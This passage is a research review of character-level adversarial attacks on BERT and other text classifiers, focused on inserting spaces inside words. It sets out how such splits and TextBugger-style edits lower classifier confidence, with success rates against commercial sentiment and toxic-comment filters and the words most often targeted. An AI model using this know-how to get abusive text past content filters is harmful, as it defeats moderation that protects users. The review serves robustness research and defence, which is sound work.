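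These senses of "out of vocabulary" give different answers for the same split. In the invented vocabulary, "rming" has no entry, but the tokeniser can build it from smaller pieces, so it does not become an unknown token. In "c harming", both halves have entries, so neither is out of vocabulary in any sense that applies to the tokeniser. The same is true of "ch arming", "char ming" and "charm ing", so four of the seven splits replace one vocabulary entry with two others.

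Splitting an ordinary English word should almost never produce BERT's unknown token, because the tokeniser can fall back on single letters. Liu and colleagues found all 26 letters among the continuation pieces, which are marked with "##". The vocabulary should also list every letter without the mark, because the second half of a split word starts with an unmarked piece.

*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports how many attacked sentences contained at least one unknown token. The paper's own attack, Charmer, inserts, deletes or replaces single characters, and it can add spaces. When Charmer attacked BERT, the share of sentences with an unknown token was 0% on four of five datasets and 10.76% on QNLI, in which the model judges whether a sentence answers a question.

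The exception comes from unusual characters. Charmer may use any character that occurs in the dataset, and QNLI contains 233 different ones, including Greek, Cyrillic and Chinese characters, while the other four datasets have between 55 and 82. BERT can't represent some characters, such as ₮, the Mongolian currency sign. But the attack did not need unknown tokens to work. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues removed such characters from its alphabet, its success rate on QNLI stayed at 97.68%, and the average number of edits rose only from 1.94 to 1.95.

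TextBugger produced unknown tokens in 17% to 50% of the attacked sentences, depending on the dataset. Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain that the attack is designed to introduce them to force an error. They probably come from the look-alike characters it substitutes, since its other spelling changes, including the added space, use only ordinary letters and spaces. DeepWordBug, an attack that modifies the characters of important words, produced no unknown tokens on any dataset.

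Charmer's most common edits are inserted punctuation marks, so its figures don't measure word splits alone. But the 0% share on those four datasets covers every edit, so any spaces Charmer added inside words there produced pieces that were in BERT's vocabulary.

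## What the model makes of a word in unfamiliar pieces

The second premise in the case against BERT is that the model computes a worse representation from the new pieces. New pieces don't necessarily have this effect, because BERT's layers combine them and may recover much of the word. Most of the evidence comes from words that a tokeniser splits without an added space, such as "ashtray", which becomes [ash, ##tray]. These words contain no space, and many appeared in BERT's training data in exactly this form, so they don't test the effect of a false word boundary.

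### Early comparisons of BERT's vectors

In *Domain adaptation challenges of BERT in tokenization and sub-word representations*, Nayak, Timmapathini and colleagues (2020) examined the smaller lower-case BERT without fine-tuning. They took each word's vector from the last layer, averaging the vectors of the pieces when a word had more than one. They compared words by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

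"Cabbage" has its own vocabulary entry, and its similarity to "onion" was 0.88. Its similarity to its own misspellings was lower: 0.33 for "ccabbage", 0.44 for "cababge" and 0.63 for "cabbagee". In a collection of common spelling errors, the average similarity between a word and its misspelling was 0.47 for errors near the start of the word, 0.49 in the middle and 0.55 near the end. Nayak and colleagues attribute this to the longest-match rule, since an early error affects every later choice of piece. Being near the end helps less when the error is an added space, because "cabbagee" still contains the piece "cabbage" and "cabbag e" does not.

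One of their comparisons includes an added space. BERT cuts "unsaturated" into [un, ##sat, ##ura, ##ted], and its similarity to "saturated" was only 0.30. Adding a space after "un" raised the similarity to 0.81, because the tokeniser could then use the entry "saturated". This is only one example, and a high score was likely because the average for "un saturated" includes the vector for "saturated" itself. A high score isn't clearly desirable either, as the two words are opposites. Still, a space at a real boundary inside a word can apparently give BERT pieces that are more familiar than those its tokeniser produces without the space.

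To see whether context helps, Nayak and colleagues took the sentence "pork has saturated fat" and replaced "saturated" with the pieces ##sat, ##ura and ##ted. The similarity between the two versions was 0.57, compared with 0.35 outside a sentence. The vocabulary entries nearest to the intact word included "bacon", "nutrition" and "cereal", while those nearest to the fragments included "destruction", "egypt" and "erosion". Nayak and colleagues attribute this to attention, which was weaker in the first layer between the fragments and "fat" than between the intact word and "fat". Part of that difference may be an artefact of averaging over three fragments, only one of which is next to "fat". The ## marks also make the input equivalent to "pork hassaturated fat", so the example tests a missing space rather than an added one.

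### A larger test with word pairs

Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel (2024) ran a much larger test in *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content*, with about 100,000 pairs of nouns or verbs. They took the words from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, and computed a reference similarity for each pair from the words' positions in it. For example, "accordion" and "guitar" score 0.80, while "ashtray" and "weather" score 0.24. For each word, they ran ten web sentences containing it through the model and averaged the word's ten vectors.

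The test compares how the model's cosine similarities and the reference rank the pairs. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. The reference is rough because its correlation with human judgements ranges from 0.10 to 0.64 in older collections. Differences between groups of pairs are therefore more informative than any one score.

Multi-piece words also tend to be rare, which could lower their scores for other reasons. Garí Soler and colleagues therefore repeated the test with words that occur between about 180 and 5,600 times per billion. These are BERT's correlations, by how many words in the pair have several pieces:

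| Type of word | All pairs: none | One | Both | Similar frequency: none | One | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns with one meaning | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Verbs with one meaning | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Nouns with several meanings | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Verbs with several meanings | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

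Garí Soler and colleagues conclude that representations of multi-piece words are often, but not always, worse. Results are worse for these words in three of the four groups, and the researchers could not explain why nouns with several meanings are the exception. The pattern remains after controlling for frequency, but the drop for BERT is then statistically significant only for nouns with one meaning, partly because the matched sets are much smaller.

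Their own data give reason to doubt that the cutting causes all of this. They also tested CharacterBERT, a variant that builds each word's vector from its letters instead of cutting the word into pieces. On verbs with one meaning and similar frequency, its score fell from 0.54 to 0.32 when BERT would have cut both words, a larger drop than BERT's. On nouns with one meaning, its score fell from 0.52 to 0.47. Some of these words must be harder to represent for reasons unrelated to the tokeniser.

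Other results from the study help to predict which word splits would do the most harm:

- **Number of pieces.** More pieces did not reliably mean a worse result. When both words were multi-piece nouns with one meaning, BERT scored 0.37 on pairs with five pieces or fewer in total and 0.49 on pairs with more.
- **Place of the cut.** For pairs of multi-piece nouns with several meanings, BERT scored 0.52 if the cuts left the roots whole and 0.38 if they broke one. In two of six such comparisons, however, it did slightly better with broken roots. A space before "-ing" in "charming" should therefore usually do less harm than one inside the stem.
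- **Short fragments.** Averaging all the pieces worked better than keeping only the longest. For pairs of multi-piece nouns with one meaning, the scores were 0.43 and 0.26, so the short fragments also carry some of the meaning.

The study also replaced BERT's tokeniser with FLOTA, which looks for the longest vocabulary entries anywhere in a word and sometimes omits letters. BERT had not trained on words cut this way. On pairs of multi-piece nouns with one meaning, its score fell from 0.43 to 0.34. The missing letters explain only part of the loss, because BERT also did worse on pairs that kept all their letters. Garí Soler and colleagues suspect that the mismatch with pre-training explains the rest. A word split creates a similar mismatch, so this may be the study's closest parallel, although FLOTA adds no space.

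In a second task, the model had to judge whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Garí Soler and colleagues trained a simple classifier on single-piece words, with cosine similarity as its only input. The test sets had equal or nearly equal numbers of "same" and "different" answers, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. BERT reached 70% with single-piece words and 57% when both forms had several pieces. CharacterBERT reached 67% and 66%.

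BERT does worse in this task, but its vectors may still contain the information it needs. Two multi-piece words tend to have more similar vectors than two single-piece words, whatever they mean, so the classifier's threshold no longer fits. The classifier recognised only 18 of 97 pairs with different meanings. Such a shift would help an attacker as much as a real loss of information, because a sentiment classifier also learns its weights from intact text. A defender might be able to correct the shift by retraining the classifier, but could not recover information that the vectors had lost.

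Garí Soler and colleagues warn against comparing raw similarities between single-piece and multi-piece words. Nayak and colleagues made such a comparison with "onion" and "ccabbage". The resulting bias looks too small to explain the gap between 0.88 and 0.33, but it makes the size of the gap unreliable.

### How a model rebuilds a word

In BERT's early layers, pairs with multi-piece words lag behind in the same three groups. They then improve faster than the other pairs as the vectors pass through the network. This suggests that the layers use context to reassemble words, but does not show how.

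Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, traced the process through the 32 layers of Llama2-7B, a text-generating model. They took words that have their own vocabulary entry and cut each at random into two to five pieces, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", without adding a space. After each layer, they compared the last piece's vector with the input vector of every vocabulary entry, and counted a success if the nearest one belonged to the original word. They used the last piece because, in a text-generating model, only that piece has access to the whole word.

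At layer 15, the last piece matched the original word in more than 80% of cases, and 93.2% of the words matched in at least one layer. When Kaplan and colleagues introduced typos instead, matches peaked at about 40%, and 66% of the words matched in at least one layer. The model therefore recovered split words, which keep all their letters, much more often than misspelled ones.

According to Kaplan and colleagues, the repair has two stages:

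1. In the first few layers, attention carries information from the earlier pieces to the last one. The last piece of a two-piece word gives the piece before it much more attention than a single-piece word gives the word before it. In most later layers, it gives it less.
2. The feedforward networks, the part of each layer that processes every vector separately, then add a vector that resembles the whole word's own entry. The effect is like looking the word up in an internal dictionary.

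Researchers tested the second stage by cutting words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and switching off the feedforward updates that resembled the whole word. These updates occurred in only about 5% of the layers, but without them the success rate fell from 85% to 18%. Switching off the same number of random updates had almost no effect.

The repair also affects the model's answers. When asked for the capitals of countries, Llama was right 95% of the time with intact country names and 88% with split ones. Accuracy with split names fell to 74% when Kaplan and colleagues switched off random updates, and to 41% when they switched off the updates that resembled the country's name.

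The internal dictionary does not cover every word. Kaplan and colleagues took words that Llama's tokeniser normally splits, fed the vector for each word's last piece back into the model, and prompted it to repeat the word. For 22.6% of the words, this failed with vectors from every layer. A random split often falls on a common word that the tokeniser normally keeps whole. Such a word is more likely to be in the internal dictionary, so the model could repair it more easily.

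*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) reports that models reconstruct word-level units in their hidden layers even when their input is split into single characters, and that they use these units in later computation.

Some evidence about BERT itself comes from the Chinese model, which receives every character as a separate word. *Does Chinese BERT Encode Word Structure?* (2020) found that some of the model's attention patterns follow word structure, and that a simple classifier could identify word boundaries well from the model's middle layers. A BERT-style encoder can therefore learn to group pieces that arrive as separate words. But the Chinese model had to do this in every training sentence, whereas the English model's training text seldom contained words with a space inside them.

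### The same text in other pieces

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, measured how non-canonical tokenisation affects a model's answers. They gave three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters the same questions from 20 benchmarks, with the text cut either at random into smaller pieces than usual or into single characters. The table shows how much of its normal performance each model kept on average:

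| Model | Random pieces | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1 | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2 | 73.1% | 62.0% |

This test is severe because it resplits the whole text, not just a few words. Some losses were also larger than the averages. On yes/no questions about a passage, a task close to classification, random pieces lowered Qwen's accuracy from 84.8% to 79.8% but Llama's from 86.2% to 67.0%. All three models lost a larger share of their performance on multiple-choice questions than on free-form questions. Zheng and colleagues suspect that a model writing a longer answer benefits from the normally split words it has already written.

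Unusual pieces can even help a model. When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits of long numbers in threes from the right, Llama's accuracy on addition and subtraction rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

They then looked for the training stage at which this robustness appears. Models that had only been pre-trained produced nonsense when given text split into characters. In the better of the two they tested, fewer than a third of the output words were among the 10,000 most common in English. Models gave fluent answers after supervised instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of instructions and responses. After this tuning, 79% of a smaller Llama model's output words were among those 10,000 words, but the share was only 7% when the training examples lacked the formatting that separates the instruction from the response.

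The pre-trained model's trouble with oddly cut words seems to lie in generating text rather than in recognising the words, so BERT wouldn't necessarily cope badly just because it has no instruction tuning. When Zheng and colleagues asked Llama-3.1 to repeat such words, the pre-trained version succeeded 90.8% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 92.0%. Neither could reliably tell an oddly cut word from a misspelled one. Zheng and colleagues propose that the pre-trained version recognises the words, treats them as misspellings and imitates the supposed mistakes. BERT doesn't continue a text, so it can't fail this way. Its far smaller network may still recognise the words less well, since the stronger models in the study were also more robust.

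Pawar, Apte and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Words, Broken Performance*, took the opposite approach and left the text and its pieces alone. They asked whether models make more errors on inputs whose words the tokeniser happens to cut badly. Their most successful measure gives each multi-piece word w a penalty:

penalty(w) = (weight ÷ k) × Σ (1 − P(piece | preceding text))

Here k is the number of pieces and P is the probability the model assigns to each piece, given everything before it. "Antibiotics", which one model receives in four pieces, therefore gets a lower penalty if "bacteria" appears earlier in the sentence. A single-piece word gets no penalty. The weight is 2 for common nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and 1 for other words.

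Pawar and colleagues tested four generative models on seven tasks. When they scored each input by its highest word penalty, the inputs a model got wrong had significantly higher scores than those it got right in 17 of the 28 model-task combinations. Counting the multi-piece words instead gave a significant result in 12. Chance alone would produce one or two, although the tests are not independent and 17 is the best result from several versions of the penalty.

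The correlation has other possible causes. Tokenisers tend to split rare names, and questions about rare names are hard. All four models failed to place the Raysko Praskalo waterfall in Bulgaria, and all four placed Helsinki in Finland, even though for two of them the tokeniser split "Helsinki" into several pieces. Length also matters. In the task of finding names in a sentence, the total number of pieces predicted errors in all four models, but the average penalty per word did not predict them in any. Pawar and colleagues claim only a correlation and call bad tokenisation a weak cause of errors. Zheng and colleagues' experiments are better evidence of causation because they change the pieces and keep the words the same.

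### What a real space adds

These experiments on generative models change or compare the pieces without putting a space inside a word. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026), which studies how Llama 2 rebuilds cut words, splits "table" into "_ta" and "ble", where the underscore stands for the space before the word. Typing "ta ble" would also add an underscore to the second half, just as an added space removes the ## mark in BERT.

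It makes sense for a model to treat a piece differently when it has a space in front. In ordinary text, letters inside a word depend heavily on those just before them, but the letters at the start of a word depend little on the spelling of the previous word. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026) demonstrates this with a tokeniser that cuts words into blocks of three letters. After training, a classifier could recover information about spelling from a piece's vector with 80.3% accuracy when the piece had no space in front, but with 50.1% accuracy, no better than guessing, when it had one. Training on normally spaced text therefore gives a model little practice at joining fragments across a space.

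This could weaken the first stage of the repair that Kaplan and colleagues describe. The last piece of a word attends more to the piece before it than the first piece of a new word does. If the model treats "ble" as a new word, less information from "ta" may reach "ble", leaving less for the internal dictionary to use. The rest of the sentence may still supply the missing information, as it does for other ambiguous pieces.

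BERT may be better or worse than Llama2-7B at recognizing a split word. Its two-way attention lets each half of the word collect information from the other, but the smaller BERT has about one-sixtieth of Llama2-7B's parameters, and its internal dictionary, if it has one, may be poorer. The success rates from Llama therefore can't be used as estimates for BERT.

Kaplan and colleagues' method could measure the effect of the space in Llama with a small change. An experimenter could cut the same words at the same places, with and without a space, and count how often the last piece's vector matches the original word. A rate near 80% with the space would mean that the space hardly matters, while a rate below the 40% for typos would mean that it does more damage than a wrong letter. For BERT, the experimenter would need to check the vectors of both halves.

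## Whether people still understand split words

Calling a random word split an attack requires showing that people still understand the text that misleads the model. There are several standards for understanding, and a split can meet one but fail another.

Most people who read the review "The food was aw ful." would probably recognise the word "awful" and judge the review unfavourable, which preserves its original label, but they would also notice the extra space.

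A reader can label a long review correctly without working out the damaged word, because other sentences make the opinion clear. The formal definition of an attack depends only on the label. But someone writing a hateful post needs readers to recover the words, because the insult has to reach its target.

### Tests with human readers

Gröndahl and colleagues claim that inserted spaces have little effect on readability, but none of their experiments involved human subjects. They cite psychological research to support two of their other changes, swapping letters in the middle of a word and replacing letters with digits, but none for added spaces, so their claim is only a plausible judgement.

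Li and colleagues tested 297 readers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They sampled 500 original and 500 altered texts from film reviews and Wikipedia comments. The target classifier had already mislabelled every altered text. The readers labelled each review as positive or negative and each comment as toxic or non-toxic, and marked any words that looked suspicious.

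The workers gave the expected label to 95.5% of the original texts and 94.9% of the altered ones. With 3,177 annotations in total, this gap of 0.6 percentage points is within sampling error. Nearly all the mistakes on both kinds of text involved a few ambiguous samples. Every altered text had been misclassified by a model, so the result also shows that people understood texts that the models got wrong.

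However, the altered texts mixed all five of TextBugger's changes, and Li and colleagues do not break the labels down by type of change. If a fifth of the altered texts relied on added spaces, and these texts account for the whole gap, readers would have mislabelled about 3% more of them. Allowing for sampling error, the figure could be nearer 10%. A very large effect of spaces on labels is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible.

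It is also weak evidence that readers recovered the altered words. The Wikipedia comments averaged 55 words, and the attack on one model changed about six of them. The sample film review that contains "awf ul" also includes a complaint that the film has no plot, so a reader could skip the broken word and still label the review correctly.

The workers found 30.1% of the added changes and 38.0% of the errors already in the texts. Added spaces were the easiest change to find, and replacements with a similar word were the hardest. People who weren't looking for suspicious words might notice fewer, but a space is probably a poor choice for an attacker who wants to avoid attention.

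Sun and colleagues tested only whether people notice a change. They gave ten people 100 film-review sentences containing one to five typos each, and allowed three seconds per sentence. The typos were in the words with the most influence on BERT's answer, in those with the least, or in random words. The table shows the average number of sentences in which a person detected any typo:

| Words with typos | 1 typo | 2 typos | 3 typos | 4 typos | 5 typos |
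|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential | 15.9 | 15.8 | 25.1 | 20.8 | 18.8 |
| Least influential | 19.8 | 28.7 | 33.4 | 38.7 | 41.3 |
| Random | 20.0 | 33.4 | 39.9 | 44.2 | 45.6 |

Even with five typos in random words, people noticed something wrong in fewer than half the sentences. Typos in the least influential words stood out more than those in the most influential ones. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because the least influential words are often very common, such as "it's", which was misspelled as "ut's".

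These numbers can't be applied to word splits. One of the six kinds of typo was an insertion, which could be a letter or a space, and the results don't separate the two. A person who missed a typo may have read the intended word without noticing the error, or may have run out of time before reaching the typo.

### Spaces inside compound words

Psychologists have studied spaces inside words more directly, mostly with compounds such as "airplane". Elsherif, Catling and Frisson (2019), in *Two words as one*, showed students 236 compounds, one at a time, and timed how soon they began to say each aloud. One group of 48 students saw the normal spellings. Another 48 saw the compounds split, as in "air plane", and were told to say the two parts as one word. Both groups took 495 milliseconds on average, and they named 98.7% of the intact words and 99.5% of the split ones correctly.

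The students therefore recovered the compounds almost perfectly, but under favourable conditions. They knew they had to join the parts, and the space always fell between two meaningful words. The compounds averaged 8.6 letters, so a random space would land on that boundary only about one time in eight. The result is a fair guide to how well people understand splits between meaningful parts, such as "charm ing", but a poor guide for splits that break up a meaningful part, such as "charmi ng".

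Saying a word aloud doesn't prove that the speaker has understood it, so Elsherif and colleagues also looked for signs of understanding. When a space split the compounds, students responded faster to those that people learn early in life and those that are easy to picture. The age at which people learn the separate parts also mattered, though it had not for intact compounds. Elsherif and colleagues conclude that readers process the halves as separate words and also spontaneously combine them into the whole.

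A space can even speed up recognition. In *Age-of-acquisition affects object recognition and compound word identification*, researchers measured how long a compound word had to be on the screen before students could identify it. The average was 79.1 milliseconds for intact compounds and 71.4 milliseconds for split ones. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the two averages came from separate groups of students.

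This advantage disappears when people read for meaning. *The English spaced compound word database* (Riedmann, Juhasz and colleagues, 2026) reviews the eye-tracking evidence. In one set of experiments, Juhasz compared compounds in their usual spelling with versions that had a space added ("soft ball") or removed ("frontdoor"). A space shortened readers' first look at a compound, but they looked at it again and spent more time on it overall. Falkauskas and Kuperman later found a similar pattern. The space apparently helps readers find the parts but makes it harder to work out the meaning of the whole.

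The meaning of the parts also matters. A "flagpole" is a pole for a flag, but a "dumbbell" has nothing to do with being dumb or with bells. Elsherif and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Frisson and others in which compounds like "dumbbell" took longer to read than compounds like "flagpole", but only when the compounds were written with a space. This suggests that a split slows readers more when it produces real words that point to the wrong meaning.

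Some spaces inside compounds would not look like errors to a reader. According to Riedmann and colleagues, Kuperman and Bertram found 2,306 noun compounds with more than one spelling in the English Wikipedia, and 984 of them alternated between a spaced and an unspaced form. Splitting one of those 984 at the usual place replaces one accepted spelling with another.

### Several splits in one sentence

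The closest experiments on text with many misplaced spaces used Tibetan and Chinese, which do not normally put spaces between words. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Visual Word Segmentation Cues in Tibetan Reading*, tracked the eye movements of 72 native speakers as they read 80 sentences. Some sentences had spaces between the words. Others had the same number of spaces in the wrong places, so the letters between two spaces did not form a word.

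Students reading Tibetan took longer and moved their eyes backward more often when spaces were misplaced than when the text was written normally. Correctly placed spaces made them read faster. The two spaced versions had the same number of spaces, so the difference between them must come from the spaces' position, not the extra length. The students answered about 90% of the comprehension questions correctly, but that average covers every version of the sentences, so the score for misplaced spaces could be lower.

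Misplaced spaces had a modest effect on Chinese readers. In *The Trade-Off Between Format Familiarity and Word-Segmentation Facilitation in Chinese Reading*, readers spent an average of 3,993 milliseconds looking at a sentence with spaces between the words, 4,312 with misplaced spaces and 4,385 with no spaces, which is the usual Chinese format. Readers were 8% slower with misplaced spaces than with correct ones, but no slower than with the usual format. The comparison with correct spaces is more relevant to English, which normally has spaces between words.

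Split words may hinder English readers more than Tibetan readers, because English readers depend on spaces to find words. *Reading without spaces* cites earlier experiments in which removing the spaces from English text slowed reading by about 40% to 70%. Adding a few false spaces should slow it less, because the real ones remain. But the Tibetan experiment kept the smallest meaningful units whole, while a random split in English often cuts through one, as "cha rming" does to "charm".

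Small error rates per word can also add up. If a reader recovers each split word with a probability of 99.5%, the rate for "air plane" and similar compounds, they have about a 95% chance of recovering all the words in a sentence where Gröndahl and colleagues' method has split ten. If splitting words at random positions lowered the rate to 95% per word, that chance would fall to 60%.

This calculation assumes that readers recognise each word independently of the others, which is unlikely. In "The act ing is char ming but the st ory dr ags", each split word removes some of the context a reader would use to recognise the words around it. But a reader who has rejoined two words will expect more splits, like the students who knew that they had to join the parts. Even if a reader missed one word in ten, the label would often stay the same.

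### Splits that create another reading

Some splits produce a sentence that makes sense but means something else. For example, an added space can turn "therapist" into "the rapist". In "My the rapist was kind", readers can tell from the broken grammar that the two halves belong together. But the headline "Therapist denied bail" becomes "The rapist denied bail", which is grammatical and plausible, so a reader who saw only this version would have no reason to suspect that the original word was "therapist".

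"Notable" works the same way. Most readers could probably tell that "a not able cast" should be "a notable cast", because the phrase is so awkward. But "The cast is notable" becomes "The cast is not able", which reads more like criticism than praise.

The definition of an attack assumes that the original label y is still correct for the altered text. If readers take "The cast is not able" as criticism, the correct label has changed from favourable to unfavourable, and a classifier that changes its answer to match is right. If readers disagree about the sentence, there is no single correct label to test the classifier against. In either case, the sentence is not an adversarial example, but a program that compares the new answer with the old label would still count a changed answer as a successful attack.

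Whether a split name causes a problem depends on the task. "Invite joanna and sam" can become "invite jo anna and sam", which might mean two guests or three. This ambiguity doesn't matter for sentiment classification, but it leaves name extraction without a clear right answer. Unfamiliar surnames are even harder to recognize when split, because the reader doesn't already know how they are spelled.

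Gröndahl and colleagues required that their typos not make readers mistake one word for another, but they set no such condition for added spaces. When they discuss removing spaces, they argue that changes in spacing rarely turn one English sentence into another grammatical one, so ambiguity does not arise. Such changes are probably rare for random splits in complete sentences, since the surrounding grammar usually rules out the other reading, as it does in "My the rapist was kind". Headlines, search queries and short posts provide less context for ruling it out.

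Splits chosen to fool a model are more likely than random ones to cause this problem. "Not able" may well lower the model's confidence in the favourable label more than any other split of "notable" because it reads as criticism. Successful attacks could therefore include an unusually large share of texts whose correct label has changed. Li and colleagues guarded against this by having people label texts that had already fooled a classifier. For a test of splits alone, a program could flag every split that leaves two dictionary words, and readers could then label those texts without seeing the originals.

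## How far accuracy falls

The last premise is that a word split turns a correct prediction into a wrong one. The most direct measurements of this come from classifiers older than BERT. Most of the evidence on BERT itself is about letter typos or attacks that mix added spaces with other changes.

### Splitting every content word

To test random word splits alone, Gröndahl and colleagues split every content word in the hateful posts of each test set at a random place and left the ordinary posts intact. They scored the classifiers by F1 on the hateful class, which combines the share of hateful posts that a classifier catches with the share of its flagged posts that are hateful. They then added a randomly split copy of every training text, retrained the classifiers, and repeated the test.

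| Classifier and data | Intact posts | Split posts | Split posts, after training on splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character-level regression, Wikipedia comments | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Character-level network, Wikipedia comments | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Word-level CNN+GRU, racist or sexist tweets | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| Word-level LSTM, racist or sexist tweets | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Word-level CNN+GRU, tweets on refugees and Muslims | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.63 |
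| Word-level CNN+GRU, hateful or merely offensive tweets | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Word-level regression, the same tweets in three classes | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.44 |

CNN+GRU and LSTM are neural network designs that many researchers used before Transformers. All five word-level models lost much of their score, while the two character-level models lost nothing.

F1 is not an attack success rate, but it can be converted into a rough one. Suppose the first CNN+GRU model originally missed as many hateful posts as it raised false alarms. Out of 100 hateful posts, it then caught 76 and raised 24 false alarms. The splits don't affect the false alarms, because the ordinary posts stay intact, so the number of hateful posts h that it still catches follows from

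0.43 = 2h ÷ (h + 24 + 100)

This gives h = 34, so the splits hid 42 of the 76 posts the model had caught, a success rate of about 55%. The same calculation gives about 51% for the LSTM and 92% for the model of tweets on refugees and Muslims.

That last model probably did so badly because it had learned to associate the unknown token, which stands in for words it does not know, with ordinary speech. In a separate test, Gröndahl and colleagues gave it offensive tweets that were not hateful, and it correctly labelled 89% of them as not hateful. This was an accident of the same association, since the model did not know over 40% of the words in an average tweet. Splitting the content words of a hateful post produces many more unknown tokens, which would push the model towards labelling the post as not hateful. BERT seldom needs the unknown token, so the fall from 0.69 to 0.08 is a poor guide to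 how BERT would do.

The character-level models were safe because they count strings of one to five characters, and a random split removes only the strings that cross the new space. "Charming" contains 30 strings of these lengths, and a split leaves about 23 on average. BERT falls between the two designs. It usually keeps all the letters of a split word, but it can lose every piece it would have used for the intact word.

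The number of splits also matters. A 20-word tweet with ten content words gets ten splits, and Gröndahl and colleagues did not test splitting fewer words. The lower scores alone do not prove a successful attack without tests on readers.

Training on split posts recovered 70% to 90% of the score that the word-level models had lost. Gröndahl and colleagues had expected this defence to work less well because the number of possible combinations is huge, but one split copy of the training data was apparently enough for a model to learn many of the word halves. The character-level models, whose scores splitting had not lowered, did slightly worse after the extra training.

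For the character-level models, the researchers also tried removing every space from the training and test texts. An added space then has no effect, and F1 was 0.74 for the regression and 0.72 for the network. Word-level models can't use this method because the whole post would become one unknown word. It would also suit BERT badly, because its tokeniser would treat everything up to the next punctuation mark as a single word, and nearly every piece would carry the ## mark.

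### Splits and typos in the same classifiers

Most tests on BERT use letter typos, so it would help to know whether typos and splits reduce accuracy by similar amounts. Gröndahl and colleagues tested both on the same seven classifiers. Their typo program swapped two letters in a word, leaving the first and last in place.

Typos lowered the scores of the two character-level models from 0.75 to 0.60 and 0.55, although splits had not affected them. Among the word-level models, typos lowered scores more than splits did for the first CNN+GRU model in the table (0.27 against 0.43), about as much for the LSTM (0.40 against 0.42), and less for the other three.

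A typo result can therefore overstate or understate the effect of splits. Like the character-level models, BERT keeps the letters, which is a reason to expect typos to hurt it more than splits. But this inference is weak, because BERT processes word pieces, while the character-level models count overlapping strings.

### Choosing the words to change

Li and colleagues compared their attack, TextBugger, with a program that changed 10% of the words at random. They tested both on their own logistic regression, CNN and LSTM classifiers. Across film reviews and Wikipedia comments, the random changes succeeded on 0.5% to 2.7% of the texts. TextBugger, which had full access to the models, succeeded on 80% to 95% and changed 4% to 11% of the words.

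Li and colleagues conclude that random changes don't fool classifiers and that an attacker has to find the important words. Gröndahl and colleagues' results suggest that a program doesn't have to find them if it splits every content word, because it will also split the few words on which the answer depends. Random changes to a tenth of the words will usually miss those few.

TextBugger also worked against online services whose models Li and colleagues could only query. On long film reviews, its success rate ranged from 66% to 100% across ten services and models. It succeeded on every review that Amazon's service had classified correctly, by changing 1.2% of the words, or two to three words in a review of average length. It also succeeded every time against Microsoft's service, but had to change about twelve words per review. It was somewhat less effective against toxic-comment filters, where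 it succeeded 58% to 82% of the time.

On long film reviews, TextBugger's most common change against Amazon's and Microsoft's services was an added space. Against IBM's service and fastText, a word-vector classifier from Facebook, it mostly replaced characters with look-alikes or neighbours on the keyboard. These replacements were also the most common change in all the tests on toxic comments.

TextBugger keeps whichever change lowers the model's confidence most, and it favored adding a space. For many words, then, a split lowered confidence more than a misspelling or a similar word did, even though Li and colleagues allowed splits only in words of fewer than six letters. The words that the attack targeted most often in negative reviews include "bad", "awful" and "worst", which are short enough to split, and "stupid" and "terrible", which are too long.

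TextBugger's choices of edits do not show how often a split alone succeeds, because the attack can combine splits with other edits. In one review, it changed "weak" to "wea k" but also put look-alike characters into "unfortunately" and "terrible". Amazon's service went from rating the review 100% negative to rating it 89% positive, and the added space may have caused anywhere from very little to most of that change.

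When Li and colleagues tested altered film reviews on classifiers and services other than those the reviews were made for, only 14.5% to 39.5% succeeded. An attacker who can't query the target could therefore do much better than chance by preparing texts on another model, but not nearly as well as with direct access.

### Added spaces among other changes

Eger and Benz (2020), in *From Hero to Zéroe*, tested RoBERTa, a version of BERT that was trained for longer on more text and uses byte-pair encoding instead of WordPiece. One of their benchmark's attacks, "intrude", picks a symbol for each word it alters and inserts it between the letters. A space is one of roughly 30 symbols it can pick, so only a small share of the altered words contain added spaces.

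At the low setting, the attack targets 20% of the words and inserts a symbol into each gap between their letters with a probability of 20%. A targeted eight-letter word has seven gaps, so it gets an average of 1.4 symbols, close to the one space added by an ordinary word split. The high setting raises both percentages to 80%, which gives the same word an average of 5.6 symbols.

| Task | Clean | Low | Medium | High |
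|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech (accuracy) | 96.7% | 81.4% | 46.9% | 18.2% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another (accuracy) | 90.4% | 76.0% | 52.3% | 34.7% |
| Detecting toxic comments (AUC) | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

AUC is the probability that the model ranks a toxic comment above a harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. At the low setting, toxic-comment detection barely got worse, while the other two tasks lost about 15 percentage points. Averaging across tasks would hide this difference, which matters to someone trying to get abuse past a filter.

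Eger and Benz partly attribute RoBERTa's drop in accuracy to unknown symbols and the larger number of pieces. If the extra pieces push a text past the model's maximum length, the software cuts off the end. Ordinary word splits would rarely make a short review too long, but they could do so to a text already near the limit.

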